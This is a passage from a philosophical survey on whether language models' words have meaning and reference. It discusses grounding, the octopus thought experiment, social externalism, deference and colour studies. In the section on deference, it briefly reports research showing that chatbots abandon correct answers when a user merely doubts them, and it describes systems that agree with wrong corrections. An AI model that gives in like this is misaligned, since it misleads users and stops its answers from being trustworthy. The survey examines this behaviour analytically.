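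Searle intended the argument to cover any computer simulation of the mind. A language model learns its weights from text instead of following rules that somebody wrote, but a person could in principle do its multiplications by hand. The argument therefore applies equally to base models, chatbots and agents, and it gives no reason to think that learning from text is worse than learning in any other way. In later work, Searle also drew conclusions about consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that the original argument doesn't directly support these further conclusions, and that someone who separates understanding from consciousness can resist them.

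### Putnam's machine and Harnad's dictionary

Hilary Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) made contact with the world the central issue. Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to resemble Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, and the trail is not a picture of him. Putnam then considered a machine that passes Turing's test but has no senses or limbs. In terms that go back to Sellars, it can make moves within language but cannot enter it by seeing an apple or leave it by buying one. If two of these machines were connected, they could keep exchanging sentences about apples even after everything else in the world had disappeared.

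Putnam anticipated the reply that the machine is connected to apples through its programmers, who have seen and eaten them. He thought this connection too weak for the machine's words to refer to apples, because the machine would talk the same way if apples ceased to exist. Unlike Searle's argument, Putnam's does not rule out a robot whose words refer to things, because a machine that responded to apples and acted on them would no longer be like the ant.

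In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned the objection into a problem about learning, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) retell his best-known example in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. A learner who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each word she looks up leads only to more Chinese words, so she never learns what any of them mean. Someone who already speaks Chinese would understand the definitions, but that person's knowledge can't give them meaning for the learner.

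As a remedy, Harnad proposed that some symbols must be connected to an ability to recognise things by their sensory features. The learner can then build other symbols from these. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes" before she has seen one. Most words therefore need no direct contact with things. But Harnad's objection still applies to a base model trained only on text, because it has no initial stock of words connected to things.

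A language model gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, whereas the shape of a Chinese character in a dictionary tells the learner little about its meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this difference doesn't remove the difficulty. The model relates numbers to other numbers instead of symbols to other symbols, and someone still has to explain how any of the numbers come to be about horses. They call this the vector grounding problem.

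### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the objection to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how each islander will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of them itself.

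At first small talk causes it no trouble. When the islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for comments, the octopus can get away with "Cool idea, great job!", because it has seen similar replies to similar messages. But then a bear attacks her. She has some sticks and asks how to defend herself, and the octopus has nothing useful to tell her. The argument can be put like this:

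1. A system that learns only from text has access only to words and the patterns in which they occur.
2. The meaning of an expression is its relation to something other than words, namely what speakers use it to communicate.
3. Nobody can learn that relation from patterns of words alone.
4. A system that hasn't learned it will fail when a conversation turns to unfamiliar things, because it cannot connect the words to those things.
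5. So a system that learns only from text does not learn meanings, and its failures will eventually show this.

Premise 1 describes how a base model learns, premises 2 and 3 are philosophical claims about meaning, and premise 4 is the empirical one. The first three alone imply that the octopus lacks meanings, but much of the story's persuasive force comes from the fourth, because the reader sees the octopus fail.

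Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a base model from 2019, and its continuations contained no useful advice. Current chatbots do much better. They suggest backing away slowly and holding up the sticks to look bigger. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that models also often give plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults, and that a superintelligent octopus should do even better. In their version of the story, the islanders may never notice that they are no longer writing to each other.

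This counts against premise 4, but the comparison is imperfect. The octopus overheard only two people, whereas a chatbot has learned from a large part of the internet, including plenty of advice about bears. Human feedback has also shaped the chatbot's answers, and many current models have learned from images too. Bender and Koller similarly predicted that a model that had seen only Java programs, without examples of inputs and outputs, could not tell what a new program does. Models can now often work out what a short program will print, but real collections of code include tests that give the expected results. So models that learn from ordinary text and code have not failed as predicted, but nobody has shown that an octopus that heard only small talk would succeed.

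Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, describe the octopus as unable to determine which object is a coconut. This predicted failure is harder to test, because nobody can show a coconut to a text-only model. Eichholtz (2023), in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, discusses Anders Søgaard's proposal to match a language model's word vectors with a vision model's vectors for objects, which may be possible if the two sets have similar shapes. A combined system could perhaps pick out the coconut, but that would not settle whether the language model's word was already about coconuts or gained that meaning only when it was matched to an image vector.

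### Five senses of grounding

People who say that language models lack "grounding" don't all mean the same thing by it. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses.

| Sense | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state to a thing or property in the world | "Paris" and a map of Paris both refer to the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word to sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Football" evokes the look of a pitch and the movement of kicking |
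| Relational | A word to other words | "Bachelor" is linked to "unmarried" and "male" |
| Communicative | One speaker's interpretation of a word to another's | A listener asks someone to rephrase an ambiguous remark |
| Epistemic | A word to a store of information | MYCIN, a 1970s medical program, consulted its stored rules to suggest which infection a patient had |

They argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. The other kinds of grounding connect representations to more representations, so we can ask again how those are connected to the world. A doctor may know how MYCIN's rule about a fever relates to real patients, but in the program the rule is only another string of symbols. They make one exception, for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences the words permit.

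Sensorimotor grounding is a surprising entry on the list of failures, since it was Harnad's own solution. In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière defend its inclusion with a thought experiment. Suppose that millions of people have implants from birth that record everything they see, hear and do. Engineers train a network on the recordings, and it learns to predict the next few seconds from what came before. Its representation of "football" would be richly connected to the sight of pitches and the feel of kicking. But the network has never encountered a football, any more than a text-trained model has. Both learned from data that people produced by interacting with the world. The recordings carry far more information about footballs than text does, but on this account the difference is one of degree.

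The argument shows that a link between a word and an image is not by itself a link to a thing, but it doesn't show that images are useless. When a camera is pointing at a football, the ball causes the image, and this may be just the connection to the world that a system needs. They also argue against communicative grounding, which they describe as two speakers bringing their interpretations into line. This could happen without either speaker looking at anything. Davidson's two speakers respond to the same cow as well as to each other, so triangulation is more than communicative grounding in this sense, and the argument against communicative grounding doesn't count against it.

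Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the only kind that matters here, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved for language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree, mainly because they think training on human feedback can give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world.

### Meaning as conceptual role

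Everyone in that dispute assumes that most words need a connection to things. Piantadosi and Hill reply that Bender and Koller took this for granted. They think a word gets its meaning mainly from its conceptual role, which is how the concept it expresses relates to other concepts. If they are right, premise 2 of the octopus argument is wrong, and it becomes an empirical question whether a system can learn meanings from text. To answer it, we would have to examine how the system's internal states relate to one another, since knowing that it was trained to predict the next word would not be enough.

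They point out that people understand "perpetual motion machine", though no such machine could exist, and can reason about the King of San Francisco, though there isn't one. Even "postage stamp" does not depend on any particular kind of object. Stamps could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or consist of a scent that intelligent ants recognise. Roughly, something is a stamp if people pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver it. A model that has learned how stamps relate to payment and delivery has therefore learned an important part of what "postage stamp" means.

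Piantadosi and Hill explain how a model could learn such relations by comparing text to the movements of the moon. Physicists can work out a theory of gravity from those movements because gravity produced them. People's concepts likewise helped to produce the text they write, so a model trained to predict that text may recover some of the relations among the concepts.

The examples show less than they may seem to. Perpetual motion machines don't exist, but machines and motion do, and the phrase might get its meaning from words that refer to them. The unlimited variety of possible stamps doesn't show that "stamp" has no referent. Nobody could list every possible chair either, but "chair" still applies to some things and not to others. The view works better for some words than for others.

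The word "and" best suits the view that meaning consists of relations among symbols. Someone who accepts "The calf is red" and "The calf itches" may infer "The calf is red and itches", and from that sentence she may infer each part. Beyond these inferences, there is nothing in the world for "and" to be about. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means AND only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE to give TRUE when both inputs are TRUE and FALSE otherwise. Even this requires a little more than relations among symbols. If we swap TRUE and FALSE throughout, a symbol that behaved like AND behaves like OR, which gives FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE. To tell which of the two a system has, we need to know which sentences it accepts as true. Whether a model accepts anything in this sense is part of the dispute about judgement.

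An uncle is a parent's brother, leaving aside uncles by marriage. Anyone who learns that Sam is Mia's uncle can infer that Sam is male and that one of Mia's parents has a brother. A model can learn all this from text. But suppose we reinterpret the words for family members by swapping the sexes, so that "uncle" applies to aunts, "brother" to sisters, and vice versa. The sentence "An uncle is a parent's brother" is still true. "Mothers give birth" rules out this reinterpretation, but only if "give birth" already refers to giving birth. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the general difficulty that indefinitely many networks of representations are coherent, so something other than coherence must explain why ours fits the world. A defender of conceptual roles can answer that ordinary text connects words in too many ways for many reinterpretations to keep it true, and that the fit is no accident,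 because the people who wrote the text had uncles. But this answer appeals to where the text came from, not only to how its words are related.

Piantadosi and Hill give "justice" as an example of a word with no discernible referent. There is no object to point at, but people apply the word to verdicts, wages and the way someone has cut a cake, and they can be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière count reference to properties as well as objects, so "just" could refer to a property of a verdict. Much of the ordinary use of "justice" also takes place in words, which helps the case for text-trained models. A judge may decide an appeal entirely from documents. A model that can read the same documents is missing much less of the role of "justice" than of the role of a word that people usually apply by looking.

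"Rash" is such a word, and the reply is weakest for words like it. A model can learn from text that rashes itch and that some creams relieve them. This gives it a conception of rashes, in the sense introduced earlier, but a conception can be badly mistaken about the condition it concerns. Piantadosi and Hill discuss the similar case of "water", arguing that the word had a meaning before anyone knew that water was H₂O, and that the discovery enriched this meaning and even led people to revise what the word referred to. The first claim is plausible, but the second oddly implies that chemists who asked what water was made of were not asking about quite the same stuff that they later found to be H₂O. It is simpler to suppose that they were thinking about water throughout and found out more about it. If so, "water" and "rash" depend on something outside the network of concepts. Piantadosi and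 Hill allow for this, since they treat reference as one aspect of a word's role, important for some concepts and not for others. But if reference is important for "rash", their reply doesn't show that a text-trained model has the concept of a rash.

### Using text that other people have grounded

Perhaps a language model can use "rash" well without solving Harnad's problem at all. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models and Why LLMs Circumvent*, argue that models get around the problem by exploiting text whose authors had already grounded it. They compare two routes from a question to claims about the world. A person can consult reliable writing and interpret it. Alternatively, she can type a prompt, let a trained model produce a string of tokens, and interpret that. For a person in situation *h*, they call the model's answer sound when

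P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h).

P_AI(h) is the set of claims that the user finds in the model's answer, and P_human(h) is the set that an ideally careful reader could draw from reliable sources. The symbol ⊆ means that the second set contains everything in the first. Suppose a user asks about a ring-shaped rash after a tick bite. Reliable sources support the claims that it may be a sign of Lyme disease and that she should see a doctor. If the model adds that the rash will be gone by Friday, the answer is no longer sound. Floridi and colleagues count the addition as a hallucination even if it turns out to be true, because nothing in the sources supported it. A sound answer can also be false if the sources were wrong.

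In their diagram, people have a further link to the world, direct experience, which the model lacks. They conclude that the model's apparent competence derives from human experience and practices. This explains how a system could give useful medical advice without any grounding of its own. But in the diagram, the user turns the model's output into claims about the world. The framework assumes that the output means nothing without the user, so it cannot serve as evidence that this is true.

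A defender of models can start from Coelho Mollo and Millière's observation that the words on a photocopy get their meaning from the person who wrote the original. Language models, by contrast, mostly produce new sentences, expressing thoughts that no author had. Floridi and colleagues could reply that the words are still borrowed, even when the sentence is new. The defender can answer that a child also gets the word "rash" from other people, but when she uses it, its meaning does not depend on how her listeners choose to interpret her. So showing that a model learned its words from people is not enough to show that those words mean something only to its users.

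Coelho Mollo and Millière develop this reply in a post for the Brains Blog, a philosophy of mind site. People write about the things they see and deal with, so their text carries information about those things, and a model trained on it has an indirect causal link to them. People rely on indirect links too, since hardly anyone knows about quarks or ancient cities except through instruments, books and other people. But Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that a model trained only on text differs substantially from a person, because it depends on such links for everything, while a person reading about Troy has at least seen some cities.

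Putnam would have called the link too weak, since the model would go on writing about apples if there were none left. That is true of a base model with fixed weights, but it is also true of a sailor on a long voyage who hasn't heard the news, and his word "apple" would still refer to apples. The sailor could find out when he reached port, and an agent that can search recent reports might find out too. If Putnam's test requires only that a speaker *could* discover such a change, an agent may pass it even though a base model on its own does not.

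## Acquiring concepts through other people's words, from 1975 to chatbots

People can talk about things they could not recognise if they saw them, and in 1975 Hilary Putnam tried to explain how. His example is a speaker who has heard of elms and beeches but cannot tell them apart. She would describe either as a large tree that loses its leaves in autumn. If she points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she is wrong, because her word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches. Putnam called this reliance on experts the division of linguistic labour.

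He also imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ instead of H₂O. Nobody could tell the two apart by looking at them or drinking them. Before modern chemistry, a person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth would have had the same beliefs about what each called "water", and so the same conception of it. But their words would still have differed in content, because hers applied to H₂O and her double's to XYZ. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, trace this difference to the history of each word, because people on the two planets had used the words for different liquids.

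Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts in 1979. His patient has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it. One day his thigh hurts, and he tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread there. She explains that arthritis affects only the joints. Burge's argument, in outline, is this:

1. The patient believed that he had arthritis in his thigh. The belief was about arthritis, and it was false.
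2. Imagine the same man, with the same body and the same past, among people who also use "arthritis" for certain pains in the thigh.
3. There he would express a true belief with the same words, so that belief would not be about arthritis.
4. Nothing inside the man has changed. What he thinks must therefore depend partly on how other people use the word.

The patient accepts that he was wrong and asks what else could be the matter with his thigh. This counts against the objection to the first step that he had a private concept that also covered thighs, and so was right all along. Burge's conclusion is called social externalism, and philosophers dispute how far it extends. In a later example of his, someone takes sofas to be religious artefacts, and some philosophers doubt that people can still share a concept when their conceptions differ that much.

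### Three ways for a chatbot to share a concept

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin applied social externalism to machines that process only text. He thought a chatbot could have internal states about rashes because its job concerns patients, whereas a base model's job concerns only words. He then asked how a chatbot's concept could have the same content as ours, and found three mechanisms in the literature that would make this possible. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, reports that Butlin has since changed his position on base models.

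One way to acquire a concept through other people's words is to defer to experts. People who know little about elms are ready to change how they use the word "elm" if experts correct them, and this readiness ties their concept to the experts'. Philosophers have complained that nobody has said exactly what deference is. Under a test Butlin proposed, a system defers over a concept if it is disposed to adjust its use of the concept to match experts' use. He expected chatbots to pass, because a chatbot with an idiosyncratic vocabulary would do its job badly.

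Butlin imagined a medical chatbot whose stored information describes a tattoo as an ink mark on the skin. A user consults it about a rash that seems to come from a marker pen. The chatbot calls the pen mark a tattoo, the user corrects it, and from then on it uses the word as she does. Butlin concluded that we would have reason to credit it with the concept of a tattoo. The user is the expert here, though she may know nothing about dermatology. For technical terms, a chatbot with a good medical database might be the expert instead.

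Laura and François Schroeter proposed a different mechanism in 2016. Someone who reads "rash" twice on a page presumes, rather than infers, that the word stands for the same thing both times. She presumes the same about other people's uses, and they about hers, and this binds all their concepts into one tradition with one content. Butlin gave the example of acquiring a concept straight from the phrase "prairie style" when he learned that there is an architectural genre with that name. A medical chatbot would likewise treat "shingles" in a patient's message as standing for the same disease as "shingles" in its database, unless the patient was clearly using the word in an odd way.

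The last mechanism comes from Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan, who hold that a concept is about whatever the thinker uses it to keep track of. Suppose a walker cannot recognise a curlew's call, but his friend announces every curlew she hears. Through her reports, his thoughts about curlews vary with whether curlews are present. Fodor compared relying on other people like this to using a scientific instrument. A chatbot could track headaches by responding to users who say they have one. Some users will be lying or mistaken, but people who rely on their own eyes also make mistakes.

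The idea of tracking applies much better to a chatbot than to a base model. A user who types "I have a headache" usually has one at that moment. A base model is trained on sentences about headaches from novels, jokes and old medical leaflets, and how it processes them does not depend on whether anyone has a headache at the time.

None of the three mechanisms can show on its own that a system has concepts. They explain why Burge's patient is thinking about arthritis rather than some other ailment, given that he can think. If a clerk changes "tattoo" to "ink stain" throughout a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet matches expert usage but has no concept of a tattoo. Butlin therefore argued separately that a good medical chatbot would have to recombine its representations, as the Generality Constraint requires. For example, it would need to represent swelling in an ankle or an abdomen, and to form a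 guess such as shingles before asking questions to test it.

### Pain, colour and missing senses

Burge's patient had felt arthritis but lacked some textbook knowledge about it. A medical chatbot, by contrast, might have excellent information about the causes and treatment of headaches, but it has never had one. Some philosophers think that certain concepts, which they call phenomenal concepts, require experience, and they usually include pain and red. If they are right, a chatbot might lack even the concept of a rash, since that may depend on having the concept of red.

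Butlin replied using Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment about Mary, an expert on the science of colour who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Derek Ball argued in 2009 that Mary has the concept of red before she leaves the room. "Red" is a public word, and she has learned it from the books and papers of people who have seen red things. If social externalism is right that Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis, then Mary has the concept of red for the same reason. Her concept cannot be a phenomenal one, because she has never seen anything red.

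A believer in phenomenal concepts can answer that "red" expresses two concepts, one that Mary already has and another that she acquires when she first sees a tomato. Ball found this awkward. In her room, Mary can think that seeing red is an experience, and someone who grew up seeing red things can express a thought in the same words. Either these are different thoughts, or the second person has two concepts for one word, or he too lacks the concept that Mary lacks. The second option is less strange than Butlin took it to be, since people often have two ways of thinking about one thing, as with George Orwell and Eric Blair. But it doesn't help the sceptic much, because Mary's two concepts would have the same content despite differing in cognitive significance, so she could already think about red in her room.

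Butlin also pointed to real people. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing in infancy, learned to read Braille, took a degree and became an author. It would be odd to deny that she understood the word "red". The athlete Zion Clark was born without legs and surely understands a sentence about someone kicking a penalty, even though reading "kick" activates areas that control the legs in other people's brains.

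These cases show that people can acquire concepts without particular senses or limbs, but each of these people had others. Keller, for example, could feel an itch on her arm. No one has learned a language without any senses, so no human case closely matches a chatbot's. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a closer case, in which Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and to talk about mathematicians. They expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our speech community and that his words refer to things outside the chamber. But Izzy's message is moving because readers assume that he wants to get out. They attribute wants and thoughts to him because he is human, even before he types anything, and a sceptic will not do the same for a chatbot.

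### Chains of word use

For this reason, much of the later debate has been about the narrower question of whether the words in a model's output refer to anything. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the words might refer even if the model does not. They describe a logic student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Luke tells a friend in a message that Peano proved this. He is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved it. But to be wrong about Peano, Luke must be referring to Peano, even though his only belief about Peano is true of Gödel.

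Saul Kripke's explanation, from *Naming and Necessity* (1980), is that a name passes from speaker to speaker. People began calling a certain man "Peano", others picked up the name from them, and the chain eventually reached Luke, who doesn't need to know anything about its earlier links. Mandelkern and Linzen use this against the argument that a model can't refer because it is trained only on the forms of words, and form does not determine reference. The words in its training text belong to chains that lead back to Peano, whether or not the model has any access to that history. Their argument covers base models as well as chatbots, but a model's "Peano" belongs to the chain only if the model is part of the speech community, and they offer no proof that it is.

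Steffen Koch went further in 2025 and argued that models do take over reference in this way, because developers build them to use words as the training texts use them. The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training treats those texts only as data about which words follow which. It compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in books by Kant and A. J. Ayer, which someone could do without caring what either of them claimed. The comparison is unfair to Koch, because counting "and" discards nearly everything that distinguishes Kant from Ayer, while training preserves enough for a model to write "Ayer" when Ayer is the topic. The essay also relies partly on ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, which ChatGPT produces from what people have published about such systems, not by inspecting itself.

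The linguists Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept the argument from chains only for names and for words like "water". They ask what a chain for "democracy" or "love" could lead back to, and which place "here" could refer to when a model writes it. They also point out that models process tokens, which need not be words with a history; for example, one tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness".

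Their more basic objection is that people, not words, refer. People do so by using words, and a message about Peano only prompts its reader to form thoughts about Peano. Their example is a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. They think that even if it wrote as well as a model trained on Wikipedia, obviously nothing would follow about reference. But a follower of Kripke can agree, because the trails have no history of use and he would therefore predict that this model's words refer to nothing.

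Externalism extends beyond names and natural substances, since Burge applied it to sofas. Baggio and Murphy themselves describe a drawback of denying that a model's words refer. If a model's sentence "Peano taught in Bologna" is not about Peano, it is false only under some reader's interpretation, and checking a model's biography of him for errors would no longer be simple. Their point about "here" and "us" is harder to answer, because a shared history of use does not determine which place or group a particular use of either word refers to.

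### Libraries and newly coined names

A chain can survive only some kinds of processing. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) try to say which. They start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. A photocopy gets its meaning from whoever wrote the original, even if the machine made the copy by accident. Lederman and Mahowald call the writer's meaning basic and the copy's derivative. They stipulate that only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic meaning.

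Lederman and Mahowald begin with simpler programs to show how a model's new sentences could also have derivative meaning. Suppose a program copies single words at random from human texts and happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Each word has its meaning, but the string is an accident and, in their view, not a real sentence. Another program takes the original sentence about Shakespeare and replaces his name with one drawn at random from other texts. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false and therefore means something, even if nobody has ever thought it. This program takes words from one source and structure from another, and reliably preserves the structure. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models, with or without human feedback training, respond to whether their training text is intelligible and pass that intelligibility on to what they write.

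On the account so far, a model could produce true and false sentences about rashes and have no more concepts than a library has. But models also make up names, which is a difficulty for this view. Suppose a chatbot writes a short program for a user, calls it "Orrelby", and ten messages later warns her that Orrelby will fail on empty files. No earlier text used this name for this program, so the name can't have inherited its reference. Lederman and Mahowald think the library view can explain such cases only by becoming more complicated and less predictive than the rival hypothesis that models have some beliefs, desires and intentions.

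That supports the rival hypothesis if interpretationism is true. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well. A defender of the library view might answer that the user gives "Orrelby" its reference when she accepts the name. This answer works less well for an agent, which may create a file, name it and use the name to find the file again before anybody has read it. However, ordinary software also generates names for temporary files and uses them later, and nobody concludes that it has beliefs. New names are therefore evidence that a model has beliefs only to the extent that its use of them needs a richer explanation than the software's does.

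### Whether words need intentions behind them

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that these models' outputs have even derivative meanings. They argue that marks on a screen could have any number of meanings, that a speaker's intentions help determine which one they have, and that language models have no such intentions.

They defend the claim about intentions with everyday cases. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to be saying something true. But most people considering the case would judge that she said something false. Which kind of bat she meant apparently depends on her, not on the most natural interpretation. A similar case is "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses."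 You can't tell from the words alone who was wearing the glasses, or whose they were.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to every word, since a speaker's intentions also help to determine which language's conventions she is using. A British driver who says "boot", for example, may mean the back of a car, where a Canadian would mean something to wear. These intentions need not be conscious plans. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment. For her to intend the animal meaning of "bat", it is enough that her concept of the animal leads her to say the word.

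Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to deny that models have even such modest intentions. The most specific is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true of the vector that enters the first layer, but attention then adjusts it to the context, as it does with "bank". Their example of the name "Muhammad" has the same problem. They suggest that if the boxer Muhammad Ali dominates a model's training data, its "Muhammad" will refer to him even in a reply to another Muhammad about his credit score, but attention can also give the name different vectors for the two men, depending on the context.

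Their other reasons are stronger. Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, and the same architecture can learn from protein sequences, so nothing in its design marks its data as language. A model also picks its next token partly at random, whereas a person who hesitates between two wordings normally has one thought that both would express. But on their account, an implicit intention is an internal state with the right content that leads to the right words. Researchers can investigate whether a model has such states, and its training objective doesn't settle the question.

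Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that chatbots seem to make sense because users pretend a competent speaker wrote the text. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly, a chatbot may reply that a bat can. The user assumes that "bat" means the animal, because the answer is relevant only then, and she learns something true. They call this ersatz meaning.

Grindrod thinks that Hattiangadi and Schoubye's kind of argument sets too high a standard for each use of a word. People's intentions may have been necessary to establish a convention, but it does not follow that everyone who uses the convention later must have them too. He adapts Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. Producers know the person who bears it and can add new information about him. Consumers pick up the name and the information that goes with it, as everybody alive today has done with "Aristotle". In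 Grindrod's view, models are only ever consumers, whereas people can also be producers. Evans required a speaker to intend to take part in the practice of using a name, partly to settle which of its bearers she meant. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that the text that follows a word might settle its meaning instead, as when a mention of wings in the next sentence shows that "bat" meant the animal.

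He finds similar support in Millikan's theory of language. She holds that a word survives because speakers and hearers both benefit from a regular response to it, and that an utterance of the word is meaningful if this history helps to explain why it occurred. An ant's trail doesn't meet this condition, but a language model's output may, because the model's training text records what people found it useful to say and when.

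But Grindrod applies these theories to language because he doubts that models have thoughts with content. If he is right, a chatbot's sentence "That may be a rash" is about rashes and can be true, even though the chatbot has no concept of a rash. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* reaches a similar result with a different argument. Its author shares a first name and an email account with his son. When their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them because people set up the system for that purpose, even though no employee had either man in mind. The essay argues that a language model's words refer for a similar reason, because its designers intended it to produce true and relevant sentences and succeeded. It compares this to a thermostat that displays the right temperature. But a thermostat has no concept of temperature, so the proposal doesn't show that a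 language model has concepts.

### Deferring or only changing the answer

Deference requires more of the system itself than the other mechanisms Butlin lists, and the disagreement about intentions affects it most. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke says that anyone who picks up a name from someone else must intend to use it for the same person. Someone who hears of Napoleon and decides that this would be a nice name for his aardvark has not borrowed the name's reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention may be very slight. A small child refers to people by name without any idea of a speech community, and they see no reason to hold models to a higher standard. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the intention may be slight but deny that models have it.

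The tattoo case does not show which side is right. When the user objects, the chatbot stops calling the mark a tattoo. It may have judged that the user knew better what the word applies to, or it may have produced the kind of text that usually follows an objection. Even a base model can do the latter, since its training data contain many arguments in which somebody apologises. The two explanations predict different behaviour in other situations.

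| Situation | A system that defers | A system that only changes its output |
|---|---|---|
| The user explains that pen marks are not tattoos | Stops calling biro marks and face paint tattoos, and withdraws its advice about infected needles | Apologises, and calls the next biro mark a tattoo |
| The user insists, wrongly, that every bruise is a rash | Asks for a reason, consults a reliable source or keeps to medical usage | Agrees |
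| A dermatologist and a passer-by correct it in opposite directions | Gives more weight to the dermatologist | Follows whoever spoke last |
| The user says, "Let's call this mark my tattoo" | Goes along with her for now and keeps the ordinary use for everything else | Treats her suggestion as a correction |

Wrong corrections are the most informative, because they help show whether a chatbot is deferring to experts or giving in to whoever is talking. Suppose one chatbot accepts 90% of correct corrections and 85% of incorrect ones, and another accepts 80% and 10%. The second accepts fewer corrections overall but follows correct usage far better. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that five chatbots often gave up correct answers to factual questions when a user merely expressed doubt and asked if they were sure. That looks more like giving in than deference. But those models are now old,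 and the questions were about facts, not how to use a word. A more direct test would pair right and wrong corrections of the same word, vary who makes them, and then check how the model uses the word in sentences that nobody has corrected.

How long a correction lasts also matters. In an ordinary conversation, the user's objection is added to the text the model is working from, but the model's weights don't change. Unless the software saves a note or the developers retrain the model, the next user may meet the same mistake. An agent that writes the correction into a file and reads the file before its next task retains it longer, though this is partly due to the file. Forgetting doesn't rule out deference, since a man with severe amnesia can defer to his doctor and need the same correction the next morning. But Butlin's test was a disposition to match expert usage, and a chatbot that reverts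 with every new user has that disposition only within a conversation.

A chatbot that passed all these tests would behave much like a child learning that not every four-legged animal is a dog. People readily say that the child is learning what "dog" means. A sceptic could still argue that the chatbot lacks the intention to speak as others do, but would then have to explain what this intention adds to the behaviour and how anyone knows that the child has it.

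### When models change the usage they depend on

Putnam's speaker can rely on the experts because their use of "beech" does not depend on hers. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, argue that the patterns of usage language models learned from are losing this independence. People read, edit, copy and publish what the models write, which may change those patterns. Liapis and Panagopoulos call this recursive semantic normalization, and it can happen even if nobody trains another model on the resulting text.

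Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimates that at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024 had been processed with a language model, and that by the end of that year models had helped to write about 14% of the text of United Nations press releases. They also mention a preprint that found that words typical of chatbots had become more common in spontaneous speech. These findings concern who writes texts and which words people choose. Liapis and Panagopoulos acknowledge that they do not show that any word has changed its meaning, and that their own account is conceptual and still needs testing.

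Grindrod notes that consumers of a name could already influence its use before chatbots, for example if an ancient historian spread a false story about Aristotle. Now the same few models advise very large numbers of speakers at once. If experts begin to draft their definitions with chatbots, a chatbot that defers to those experts will partly be deferring to earlier chatbots. The damage would be limited for "beech", because botanists can look at the trees, but it could be greater for a word such as "professional", where there is much less to examine apart from how people use it.

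## What models trained on text learn about concepts, from 2021

Anyone who has the concept of orange probably knows that orange is more like red than like green. Sighted people learn this by looking. A model trained only on text could learn it only from what people have written, which includes a great deal about sunsets, fruit and paint. Since 2021, researchers have been measuring how much models can learn about concepts from text. Many of their experiments test structure, meaning whether a model relates concepts to one another as people do. Others test use, which includes applying a concept to examples and combining it with other concepts in new thoughts.

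### Colours and directions

In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested language models on colour because psychologists have measured how different any two colours look. They took English colour words that people had used to name a standard set of colour chips, and located each word in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances approximate visible differences. They then compared these distances with the distances between the same words' vectors in BERT and similar base models, which learned from text alone by filling in missing words. The two sets of distances matched better than chance, and more closely for warm colours such as red and yellow than for cool ones. The researchers traced part of the difference between warm and cool colours to how people use the words, such as which nouns usually go with them.

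One of their methods, representational similarity analysis, recurs in many later studies. Suppose people rate how different three colours look on a scale from 0 to 10, and a researcher measures the distances between the three words' vectors in a model:

| Pair | People's rating | Rank | Distance in the model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Orange and green | 7 | 2 | 0.50 | 3 |
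| Red and green | 9 | 3 | 0.45 | 2 |

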